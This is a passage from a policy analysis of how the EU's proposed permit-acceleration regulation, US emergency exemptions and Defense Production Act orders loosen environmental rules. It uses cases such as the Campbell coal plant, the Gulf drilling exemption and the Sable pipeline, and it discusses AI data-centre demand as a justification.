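To support its case, the Commission cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The report found that long and uncertain permit procedures obstruct new power supply and grids. The Commission also cites the war in Ukraine, the need to reduce reliance on others for key technologies, and the EU's ambition to lead in AI. It writes that permits for data centres still take too long, but gives no figure.

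It also skipped the formal impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that normally comes with a major proposal, citing "the urgency to act". Instead, it relied partly on meetings with interested parties and a public call for evidence. Of the 56 contributions to that call that dealt substantively with permits, 43 came from businesses or business associations, including Microsoft. These responses are good evidence of what developers find slow but weaker evidence that nature law is the cause, and many of them complained about authorities' lack of staff, knowledge and coordination.

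Critics have made that complaint their main argument. *Call for caution* (2026), a briefing for member states in the German parliament's lobby register, cites a 2024 study for the Commission on how countries apply the impact assessment directive. The briefing says the study found that delays came mainly from a shortage of staff, expertise and resources, not from the scope of environmental law. The Commission hardly disputes this. Its own introduction, discussing the Draghi report, singles out weak administrative capacity and slow digitalisation as obstacles.

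The Commission's answer is Article 12, which would require member states to give the responsible authorities enough qualified staff and money. But the Commission expects no impact on the EU budget and points governments to existing funds, such as those for regional development. The same regulation would give a planning office that is short of ecologists a legal right to more of them and a shorter deadline, and the deadline will be easier to enforce. *Call for caution* argues that under the Critical Raw Materials Act the strategic label has already pressed authorities to close procedures while environmental or safety issues remained unresolved, but it gives no example. It also cites EMILI, a lithium mine in France that is getting its authorisation under existing law. EMILI shows that the current rules can accommodate a strategic project, but one mine cannot show how long others wait.

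Critics also object that the strategic category has no clear limits. The Commission describes its list of sectors as "not exhaustive", and the list already ranges from recharging stations to ports. Changeur reports in *MEPS seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits* that Emma Wiesner, a Swedish liberal who steered the proposal through the European Parliament, argued that "strategic" has no established legal definition and that a two-tier system would be unfair to everyone else. She preferred better procedures for all projects, with the authority setting a timetable for each one at the start. A Commission representative replied in June 2026 that giving every project the same acceleration was unrealistic and could jeopardise the "truly strategic" ones.

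If staff are scarce, the Commission is right that some projects must go first, but this argument only works for a short list. Each sector added to the list slows decisions for the others on it, and a list that covers airports, chip plants, housing and data centres is becoming little different from the ordinary queue. The public-interest rule also does little for speed, because the authority must finish the whole assessment before using it, and the rule then affects only the outcome of the weighing. A government that only wanted faster decisions could keep the deadlines and extra staff and leave out the public-interest rule.

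### What governments and Parliament have done to it

Governments were cautious at first. In June 2026 they agreed a position on other parts of the package but postponed this regulation, according to Politis' *Council of EU Reaches Common Position on Simplifying Environmental Rules*. That month the Council's presidency, the member state whose turn it is to chair meetings, circulated a compromise text dated 9 June.

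According to *Call for caution*, the compromise listed airports, ports, inland waterways, semiconductor facilities, AI factories, supercomputers and data centres in Article 14 itself, so a data centre would no longer need another statute to qualify. The briefing also quotes the condition as "resilience, decarbonisation or resource efficiency". If the compromise used that wording, resilience alone would be enough, and the doubts about Irish power stations would no longer matter. *Call for caution* objects that the strategic label would bring a presumption, whereas the Commission's guidance on the Habitats Directive requires a case-by-case decision. It describes the presumption once as one of "overriding public interest" and once as one of "public interest" only. The objection is strong if the presumption covers the word "overriding". If it doesn't, the case-by-case weighing would remain, but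 with a public interest already presumed.

The presidency's compromise also went beyond the Commission's plan by directly amending the Birds and Habitats Directives, although the Commission had written that changes to them were "entirely outside" the proposal's scope. According to the briefing, the compromise extended the rule on non-deliberate harm to the destruction of nests and eggs.

The Council announced its formal negotiating position on 30 September (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2026). The position contains an exhaustive list of strategic projects, which future EU laws can extend (The Brussels Times, *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects*, 2026). Ministers also lengthened the Commission's deadlines so that authorities could complete every legal step, and changed the rule on late arguments in court to comply with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public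 participation and access to justice in environmental matters. An exhaustive list partly answers the critics, because no official can add a sector by interpretation. The stronger objection is that the list has no criterion strict enough to keep a sector off it. The complaint that later laws may extend the list is weaker, since a legislature can always amend its own lists.

Wiesner's draft for the Parliament instead deleted both Article 14 and the annex. She warned that a special regime could set dangerous precedents, for example for getting round environmental rules. The Parliament adopted its position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions. Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* reports that the centre-right European People's Party supplied 165 of the votes in favour and three groups to its right another 170. The Socialists and the Greens voted against,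 and Wiesner, whom Votemap lists as Emma Ytterell, abstained on her own report.

It is less clear whether her deletion of Article 14 survived. Votemap's account of the adopted text focuses on a demand that the Commission review the Birds and Habitats Directives and then propose revising both. The Socialists gave that demand as their reason for voting no. Wiesner may have abstained because she lost on Article 14, but the demand would explain her abstention just as well. If the Parliament kept the deletion, negotiators must decide whether a strategic category should exist at all. If it restored the article, they only have to agree on which projects belong in the category and on what terms.

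The regulation is not yet law. The Irish government, which holds the Council presidency until the end of December, wanted an agreement this year, but the Council could not open talks until the Parliament had voted, which left about five weeks. The rules for renewables have moved faster. The Commission proposed a directive on permits for energy projects on the same day as this regulation, and ClientEarth's *Reckless Risk-taking* (2026) treats the two as closely linked because both would significantly change national permit systems. The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on faster permits for renewables and grids on 18 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026).

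### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In 2026 the Commission proposed a law that its earlier text seemed to anticipate. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the proposal, describes a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Permits would be easier to get for data centres in designated "acceleration zones". The drafters seem to have copied this idea from the Renewable Energy Directive's very similar acceleration areas for projects such as wind farms, where a permit should take at most 12 months, compared with two years elsewhere.

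The summary mentions easier administrative and permit procedures but none of the annex's three tools. Data centres could still get those tools, but the route depends on what happens to Article 14. Under the Commission's version, the toolbox would apply if the Cloud and AI Development Act defined data centres as strategic and referred to the regulation. The June compromise listed data centres in Article 14, so if the Council's list still includes them, they would qualify even if the act never mentioned the toolbox. Under Wiesner's draft there would be no toolbox, and the act would need its own public-interest rule.

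A developer might also argue that only other plots inside the zone count as alternatives, since the government has chosen where data centres should go. Opponents could cite the Portuguese case, in which the judges faulted a government for comparing only routes that crossed the protected area. A zone drawn after a proper study of the region's habitats would be harder to challenge than one drawn around a substation.

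All of these texts make it easier to build AI infrastructure, and none of them affects duties on the safety of AI models. The proposed regulation applies only to assessments under the five environmental directives. The measures in the Parliament's summary of the Cloud and AI Development Act concern data centres, cloud services, public purchasing and support for industry. A company that trained a frontier model in a gigafactory with every advantage in the toolbox would still have to meet all its duties under the AI Act. If an authority found an overriding public interest in the gigafactory, that finding would excuse damage to a habitat or a river, but it would not excuse releasing the model without the required safety work.

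## Emergency declarations and presidential exemptions in the United States

In the United States, the president and cabinet members hold much of the power to set a protection aside, and they can use it within days and without a vote in Congress. Some of these powers depend on a declared national emergency, but the ones the Trump administration has used most against environmental rules do not. In 2025 and 2026, officials used them to excuse about 200 industrial sites from new air pollution limits, keep at least seven old power plants open, and free oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from a wildlife law. Their reasons included AI's electricity needs.

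### What declaring an emergency does

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register. The declaration lets the president use only powers that Congress has already written into other statutes, and he must name the ones he intends to use. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, cites a count of 150 such provisions. The act does not define "national emergency" or require specific findings or court review.

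An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which he can do every year. Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" must go to the president for signature like any other law, so Congress now needs enough votes to override him if he objects. Congress tried twice in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Justice Neil Gorsuch has called the arrangement "a one-way ratchet", and some members of Congress want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them.

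Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cited high prices, inadequate supply and the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". He told agencies to use any lawful emergency power to speed up energy production, but his definition of energy left out wind, solar and storage.

Kranz takes that omission as the clearest sign that the declaration serves a policy rather than responding to a crisis. She argues that a government short of electricity would want all of it, yet this one paused approvals for wind projects and in December 2025 halted five offshore wind farms. The administration did complain in the declaration about "intermittent" supply, and wind and solar power vary with the weather. That could justify preferring coal and gas, but it hardly explains stopping wind farms that companies were already building. Kranz also points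 out that the emergency has no natural end. Earlier declarations mostly followed events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Hurricane Katrina, whereas demand from AI may go on rising for years.

### Four clauses that need no declaration

The four clauses below let officials set aside or shorten environmental protections without a declaration under the National Emergencies Act, and two require no emergency.

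| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Conditions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Technology to meet a standard is "not available", and an exemption serves national security | The president | Two years at most, renewable | Disputed: the government denies that courts can review it |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | An emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power plants | The energy secretary | 90 days at most if the order conflicts with environmental law, renewable | The department first, then a federal appeals court |
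| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | An exemption is necessary for national security | The defense secretary, whose finding binds a committee | None in the clause itself | Lawsuits pending in 2026 |
| Interior Department rule on emergency reviews | Urgent action cannot wait for the usual environmental review | A department official | Only action needed to control the emergency | Federal courts, under ordinary administrative law |

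### Clean-air exemptions by email

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers toxic pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. No president had used its presidential exemption in the 55 years it had existed. In *A Free Pass to Polluters*, NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, counts seven uses in 2025.

Companies applied for exemptions by email. ProPublica obtained 3,000 pages of these messages and found that the White House had approved more than 180 requests (Olalde, 2026, *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*). By October 2026, the exemptions covered 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico (Lipton and Joselow, 2026, *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*). The facilities include chemical manufacturers, copper smelters, coal-fired power plants and plants that sterilise medical equipment,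 and about 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them.

The exemptions mostly postpone stricter limits and leave older ones in force. In the proclamation on iron-ore processing, for example, Trump kept the previous limits and argued that relief was necessary to sustain domestic steel capacity, according to Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025). That argument addresses the second test, national security. The first test, that the technology is not available, is harder to meet for a whole industry at once. Yet one proclamation exempted all eleven coke plants in the country, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had judged the limits achievable when it set them, but the president can sidestep that judgment, according to the same article.

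Nine months after receiving its exemption, a warehouse near Richmond, Virginia, released a large plume of carcinogenic gas into the surrounding community. Because the release was an accident, it isn't clear that the postponed rules would have prevented it.

Challengers have made slow progress in court. A federal judge put one of the main cases on hold in September 2025 because the EPA was reconsidering the rules behind it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. If the agency repeals a rule before a two-year exemption from it expires, the exempted plants never have to comply and the lawsuit loses its purpose. In 2026 the government argued in a related case that the Clean Air Act does not allow courts to review exemption proclamations, and that a court may not order relief against the president. In July Trump exempted more petrochemical plants,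 according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026).

### Power plants that may not close

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. If obeying the order means breaking an environmental law, the operator is not in violation, and neither regulators nor private citizens can sue over it. Even if a court later sets the order aside, the operator remains protected for what it did under the order. The secretary must limit the running hours to what the emergency requires and keep the plant as close to compliance with environmental rules as practicable.

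In 2005 the department used the section in a case directly involving pollution. Virginia had told the Potomac River power station to cut its emissions, and the operator responded by sharply reducing output. Washington's utility regulator feared blackouts if either of two transmission lines failed, and asked the department to have the plant run around the clock. The department refused and ordered higher output only when one of the lines was out of service. Its last order was set to expire in July 2007, just after two new lines were due to be completed. From 2020 to 2024 the department issued eight orders, all for extreme weather and all at the request of a plant owner or grid company. None lasted more than four days.

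In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its planned closure. Nobody outside the department had formally requested this. He has renewed the order every 90 days. Similar orders now cover an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania and coal plants in Indiana, Colorado, Washington state and Florida. The department issued a Florida order on 30 November 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, 2026).

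The department says that the plants prevent blackouts. It told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that an emergency need not be imminent and that Congress had left the finding to the secretary, Utility Dive reported. At the hearing in May 2026 its lawyers went further, arguing that the administration alone decides whether an energy emergency exists, according to Inside Climate News. The worry behind this position is sensible, because an operator that has closed a plant and let the staff go cannot restart it in a week, so a secretary who waits for the shortage may have no plant available to order into operation.

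The challengers replied that states and grid operators already plan for long-term supply, and that the regional grid operator had expected to have enough capacity without Campbell. On 11 September 2026 three judges ruled unanimously that the department could not keep a plant open without an imminent need. They warned that its reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute", as quoted in *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) by Earthjustice, whose lawyers argued the case. Under the ruling, the department may still act early if it can show a real shortage coming soon, but it cannot use 202(c) merely because demand may outgrow supply some years from now.

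The plant stayed open after the ruling. In November Wright issued a seventh Campbell order while the department asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, Associated Press). In December the court rejected the department's bid to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The Supreme Court may still hear the case.

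The money is also hard to recover. Running Campbell had cost more than $248 million by June 2026, according to the owner's financial filings cited by Earthjustice. Danis (2026) writes in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that electricity customers across the Midwest will pay even if a court overturns the orders. The government lost this case, like the one over the Portuguese motorway, after it had already obtained most of what it wanted.

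### Oil drilling and a whale

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that the actions they approve do not jeopardise a protected species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can grant an exemption. The ordinary test for an exemption resembles the one in Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive. At least five members must find that there is no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species, and they must attach measures to reduce the harm.

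Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act bypasses the usual exemption process by requiring the Endangered Species Committee to grant any exemption the defense secretary finds necessary for national security. On 31 March 2026, the committee granted one for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. It was the committee's first exemption since 1992 and the first anyone had sought on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The animals at risk include the Rice's whale, and government biologists think about 50 of these whales remain.

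OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Endangered Species Committee about Iran's efforts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A disrupted oil supply is a recognisable security concern, but his written finding focuses on environmental groups' lawsuits over the government's studies of how drilling affects wildlife, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. On that reasoning, the threat to national security came partly from the possibility that a judge would enforce the Endangered Species Act. The same argument could be made against any protection that people can enforce in court.

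In practice, the exemption has conditions, because the committee defined the exempted activities to include the protective measures that wildlife agencies had already set. But it removes the duty behind those measures. Environmental groups sued, and in its *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026), the NRDC asks the court to strike down both Hegseth's finding and the exemption.

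### Environmental reviews in 14 days

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The act has no emergency exception, but agencies have written rules that let them shorten or postpone the study when they must act at once. They have used these rules for wildfires, floods, oil spills and, in one case, a herd of wild horses whose habitat had burned.

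In April 2025 the Interior Department opened a fast environmental review to any company whose energy project fits Trump's emergency declaration. A company that opts in gets a short assessment in about 14 days, instead of the year the law normally allows, or a full environmental impact statement in about 28 days, instead of two years. The department approved the reopening and expansion of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing the mine's review. It published no draft and gave Native American tribes in the area a week to comment.

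The department's rule confines these arrangements to action needed to control an emergency's immediate effects. A mine that will not produce anything for months or years does not fit that limit well. The department also used the 28-day procedure for the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming, which is expected to keep producing until 2039. Companies choose the procedure themselves, so nobody has to show that a particular project is urgent. A group of states sued over the energy emergency in May 2025, but no court had ruled on the fast reviews when Kranz wrote in January 2026.

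### What judges will examine

Judges have been reluctant to ask whether an emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act is real. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C. refused to do so for the emergency declared to build the border wall, because the act gave it no standard to apply and any standard the judge invented would be a policy choice. That is probably why the states that sued over the energy emergency argue that the declaration cannot give agencies powers beyond those in their own statutes, rather than challenging the declaration directly.

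Judges are much more willing to decide whether a statute grants the power that the president claims. The leading example is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on most of the country's trading partners. That 1977 law lets a president regulate imports and freeze foreign assets to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The court held by six votes to three that it does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for government actions of vast economic or political importance.

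The justices did not decide whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were emergencies. The government's lawyer had argued at the hearing that courts essentially could not review that question. The court had taken a similar approach to the COVID-19 pandemic, which no justice doubted was an emergency. In 2022 it blocked a vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers, and in 2023 it struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt, both times because the relevant statute did not authorize the policy.

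The Campbell ruling went further because section 202(c) lists circumstances that count as an emergency, which gave the judges a text to interpret. A clause that refers only to a "national emergency" gives judges much less to interpret.

Courts can also test an official's reasons for a particular decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason seemed "contrived". But this kind of review comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to agencies and not to the president. Courts could use it to reject a hasty mine approval by the Interior Department, but it is of little use against a clean-air exemption that the president signs. The clean-air clause does have a factual test, whether the technology is available, which a judge could otherwise examine much as the D.C. Circuit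 examined the shortage at Campbell. Who decides under an exception clause may therefore matter as much as how strictly Congress worded it.

### Where AI is the stated reason

When the Energy Department renewed the Campbell order in August 2025, it cited its own July report, which forecast "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI". The department had first justified the order by one summer's demand, but a forecast covering several years would support renewals for as long as the industry grew. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning weakens that argument, because the judges left long-term growth in demand to the states and grid operators.

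Shorter orders of the traditional kind have also involved data centres. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites as a last resort. Air permits usually limit how long such generators may run, and the immunity clause protects owners who exceed those limits under an order.

In July 2025 Trump signed the administration's main measure for AI sites, an executive order that does not depend on an emergency. It aims to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, slightly more than the whole site at Iver. The order told agencies to identify types of work that need no environmental assessment, and to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. It also told the EPA to look for ways to ease permits under pollution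 laws, and the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer federal land. Because these measures are mostly exclusions, no official signs a finding that opponents could challenge.

Trump signed the order on the day he published his AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The administration argues that the country that builds computing capacity fastest will lead in a technology with military uses, that China can build power plants and data centres quickly, and that American permits take years. The Energy Department warned in its July report that rivals could set the rules for digital technology if the United States failed to power its data centres.

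The legal limits of one and two years for environmental studies suggest that the concern about delay is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument for skipping the studies. As in Europe, more staff could shorten reviews. Many data centres also need little federal permission because they stand on private land and take power from a state-regulated utility. The slow step for those projects is often connecting to the grid, which a NEPA exemption does not speed up.

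Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would exempt power systems from federal electricity regulation if they serve large customers such as data centres and stay physically separate from the public grid. Because these systems could not draw on the grid, other customers would have some protection from the cost and from blackouts. Unlike the Campbell orders, the exemption would not require a shortage or need to be renewed. It would also come from Congress, so there would be little room to dispute in court who had the power to grant it.

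Nuclear reactors raise a different problem because the rules at stake exist to prevent accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally licenses commercial reactors, while the Energy Department may authorise reactors of its own. In May 2025 Trump told the department to use that authority to site and approve privately funded reactors on its land to power AI infrastructure, with the first to operate within 30 months. The department would still review the reactors' safety, but under presidential orders to meet that deadline. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both.

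## Orders under the Defense Production Act

The emergency powers described so far mostly excuse a company from a rule. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government order a company to do something for national defence, and the company can then cite the order as its reason for not meeting other duties. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report their safety tests. In March 2026 the Trump administration used it to restart an oil pipeline that California had kept shut since a spill in 2015.

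### The Act's working parts

Title I contains the strongest powers. The president, or an official acting for him, can require a company to accept a contract and fill it ahead of its other work. Federal rules rate these orders DX or DO. A company must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary ones. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what terms. The Defense Department uses this power to reserve civilian aircraft for a military emergency.

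A separate subsection lets the president use both powers to maximise domestic energy supplies, but under stricter conditions. He must find that the materials or services are scarce, critical and essential, and that he cannot reasonably achieve the aim without an order.

Title III lets the government pay for production through purchases, loans and guarantees. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand records and reports from companies, by subpoena if necessary. The Commerce Department has long used that power to survey industries the military depends on.

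These powers depend on the phrase "national defense", which the Act defines to include military programmes, energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used this widening definition to subsidise industries they favour. The definition doesn't consistently suit either party. Farber's *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) points out that the Act makes renewable energy a national defense priority, although President Trump left wind and solar out of his energy emergency.

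The president doesn't need to declare an emergency before using the Act. Title I's general power covers whatever he "shall deem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". That wording gives judges much less to interpret than they had in the Campbell case.

### Immunity, and what expires

The immunity clause, 50 U.S.C. 4557, protects a company from "damages or penalties" for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying with an order. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid.

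Courts disagree about how far the clause reaches. In the leading case, *Hercules v. United States*, companies that had made Agent Orange, a herbicide the military used in Vietnam, under the Act's orders wanted the government to reimburse them for settling veterans' claims. In 1994 a federal appeals court read the clause as covering only liability for putting one customer's contract ahead of another's. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1996 because a defence against liability is not a promise of repayment. The appeals court's narrow reading protects a company whose other customers sue over late deliveries, while a broad reading also protects it from a state fine for breaking a safety law.

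Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Titles I and III and much of Title VII were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The immunity clause is permanent, so a company would keep its protection for what it did under an order even if the power to issue orders lapsed. Congress does sometimes let parts of the Act lapse, as it did in 2009 with the president's power to requisition private property.

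The government was still using the expiring parts of the Act in October. On 8 October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans for up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described another grant, for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. If Title III had expired, officials could honour old commitments but not make new ones, so the October plans suggest that Congress extended the powers. They don't show how long any extension lasts, or whether it came through H.R. 7688, a House bill to renew the Act, or a stopgap.

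### The 2023 reporting requirement

Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used the Act's power to collect information. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful "dual-use" models, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, more than any model was then known to have used. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and the steps they had taken in response.

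The order did not let the department delay or block a release. A company that found a serious danger had to report it but could then go ahead with the release. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to deal with production, not to supervise software. The objection has some force, because a survey of steel capacity helps the government buy steel, whereas a safety report mostly helps it judge whether a product is dangerous. The department answered that the military would come to depend on these models and had to know whether they were reliable and secure. The Act defines national defence so broadly that this argument would probably have survived in court, but Trump revoked the order, so no court had to decide.

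The episode shows that the Act can support a safeguard as well as remove one. But the safeguard lasted less than 15 months because it depended on a presidential order.

### A company that asked for an order

The Sable case began in May 2015, when a corroded pipeline on the coast of Santa Barbara County burst and released more than 120,000 gallons of crude oil, which coated seven miles of shoreline. The pipeline's owner, Plains All American, settled with the state and federal governments in 2020 through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. The decree imposed about $20 million in civil penalties and another $20 million for damage to natural resources, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Plains All American Pipeline L.P.* It also barred any restart without approval from California's State Fire Marshal, a condition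 the federal government accepted as a party to the decree.

Sable Offshore, a Houston company, bought the pipeline and the oil platforms it serves from ExxonMobil in 2024. ExxonMobil lent Sable $622 million of the $625 million price and could take the assets back if Sable did not restart production by January 2026. The two companies later extended that deadline and raised the loan's interest rate. As part of the purchase, Sable agreed to be bound by the decree.

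In October 2025 the Fire Marshal declined to approve the restart because repairs were unfinished. *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (Welsh 2026) reports that the state's rules would in effect have required Sable to repair every stretch with corrosion of 30 percent or more, while Sable claims to have repaired everything at 40 percent or more. Sable, which was under pressure from its lender, accused the Fire Marshal of changing the rules.

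Instead of doing the extra repairs, Sable persuaded the federal pipeline safety agency to reclassify the line as interstate, which reversed the agency's 2016 finding and put the line under federal supervision. The agency approved the restart plan five days later. Sable also wrote to the Energy Department on 12 December to ask for an order to operate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order on 13 March 2026, and oil was flowing the next day.

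Wright's stated reason was to secure oil for military installations on the West Coast, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026). The United States was then conducting military operations in Iran. The Justice Department (2026) reported that about 30,000 barrels a day were flowing by May.

### The legal opinion behind the order

Ten days before Wright acted, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told his department that an order could override California law. Executive agencies normally treat the office's advice as binding, but courts do not. *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) accepted Sable's account of the facts without verifying it. Its reasoning was roughly as follows.

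A presidential order under a statute has the force of federal law, so it can preempt state law if the president stays within the power Congress gave him. The statute doesn't have to mention preemption. If it lets the president tell private companies what to do, it also lets him displace state laws that interfere with his orders.

In the Office's view, the Act gives the president that power because its definitions are broad enough to make oil a "material", moving it a "service", and a pipeline a "facility". The Office also argued that the power to "allocate" covers forcing a company to produce more, not just sharing out what already exists, because the president may allocate services, which include work needed for production. It cited court rulings on the 2020 order that kept meatpacking plants open.

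An order could then displace state law in two ways. In express preemption, the order names the state laws that no longer apply. The Office thought that the president could even instruct Sable to disregard particular laws if he found this necessary for national defence. In conflict preemption, the order doesn't mention state law, and a state law gives way only where the company cannot obey both it and the order. The Office's example is a drug maker that had a state duty to strengthen a warning label and a federal duty not to change it. The Office called this a demanding standard and said that a hypothetical conflict was not enough. It declined to predict the reach of an order that had not yet been drafted.

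If an official can name any law he considers an obstacle, the demanding standard protects state laws only when he does not list them. The Office also thought that courts probably could not review the finding of necessity, because the Act leaves it to what the president "shall deem" necessary.

The consent decree was harder to displace, since it was a federal court's order and not a state law. The Office offered three arguments:

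- The immunity clause covers the fines that the decree sets for violations, and also punishment for contempt of court, including imprisonment.
- The order could count as force majeure, an event beyond the company's control that excuses it from an obligation.
- The order could be a change of circumstances that requires a judge to modify the decree.

The force majeure argument is weak because Sable had requested the order in writing. The Fire Marshal rejected it, finding that neither the order nor the pipeline agency's decision was beyond Sable's control. The argument from changed circumstances is more modest than the other two because it leaves the decision to a judge.

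### California's suit

California sued Wright and his department on 23 March 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) first argues that he misused the Act, then turns to preemption. Title I concerns contracts and the allocation of supplies, but Wright's order identified no government contract and named no buyer for the oil. His department's rules require a specific delivery date, and he wrote "immediately". They also require an allocation order to have a start and an end, but his lasts until conditions improve or he decides otherwise.

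The state also contends that Wright never properly made the two findings the Act requires for energy orders. It says the United States exports more energy than it imports, and that Sable's expected output of 50,000 barrels a day is less than one percent of the domestic market. California argues that even if the order were valid, the Act does not displace a state's pipeline safety, coastal and water laws or its rights over its own land. The pipeline crosses about four miles of Gaviota State Park, where the right to run oil through the pipeline expired in 2016. California also argues that only a court may change a court's order.

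California's best argument seems to be the one about contracts, because it relies on the statute's structure and doesn't require a judge to second-guess a security claim. The Office replies that allocation is a separate power that does not depend on a contract. That reply works only if "allocate" includes ordering a company to start producing.

### Judges who disagreed

In July 2025, state court judge Donna Geck barred Sable from restarting until it had all its approvals. She later ruled that Wright's order did not require her to lift that injunction, as E&E News' *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention* reported.

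In July 2026 federal judge Dolly Gee dismissed a suit in which Sable invoked the order against Santa Barbara County, which had denied it permits. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that Gee found Sable could not claim the denials stopped it from complying with the order, because it had shown no existing contracts that would have to give way to prioritised ones. Gee did not decide whether the Act overrides state law.

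Judge Stephen Wilson, another federal judge in the same district, took a much broader view on 19 August. He held that the Act implicitly allows preemption, and that letting states veto federal orders by enforcing their own laws "would neuter the force of the act" (quoted in Columbia Gorge News). According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*, he ruled that the order preempts any state law whose enforcement conflicts with Sable's ability to run the pipeline. He refused California's request for an injunction and barred the state parks department from suing to stop the pipeline crossing its land.

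But Wilson rejected the claim that the immunity clause lets officials excuse a company from a federal court's order. No reasonable interpretation supported it, he wrote, as quoted in KEYT's *Federal Judge Modifies Prior Court Agreement to Allow Continued Oil Production Locally*. He fined Sable $1.449 million for breaking the decree without justification. Even at $50 a barrel, producing 30,000 barrels a day would bring in that much in one day.

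He then modified the decree himself. Because the pipeline's new ownership, the energy emergency and Wright's order were changed circumstances, he replaced the Fire Marshal with the federal pipeline agency. He kept the safety requirements that apply while oil is flowing, including the substance of California's pipeline safety act, and told the federal agency to enforce them. The conditions for restarting no longer mattered because the pipeline had already restarted.

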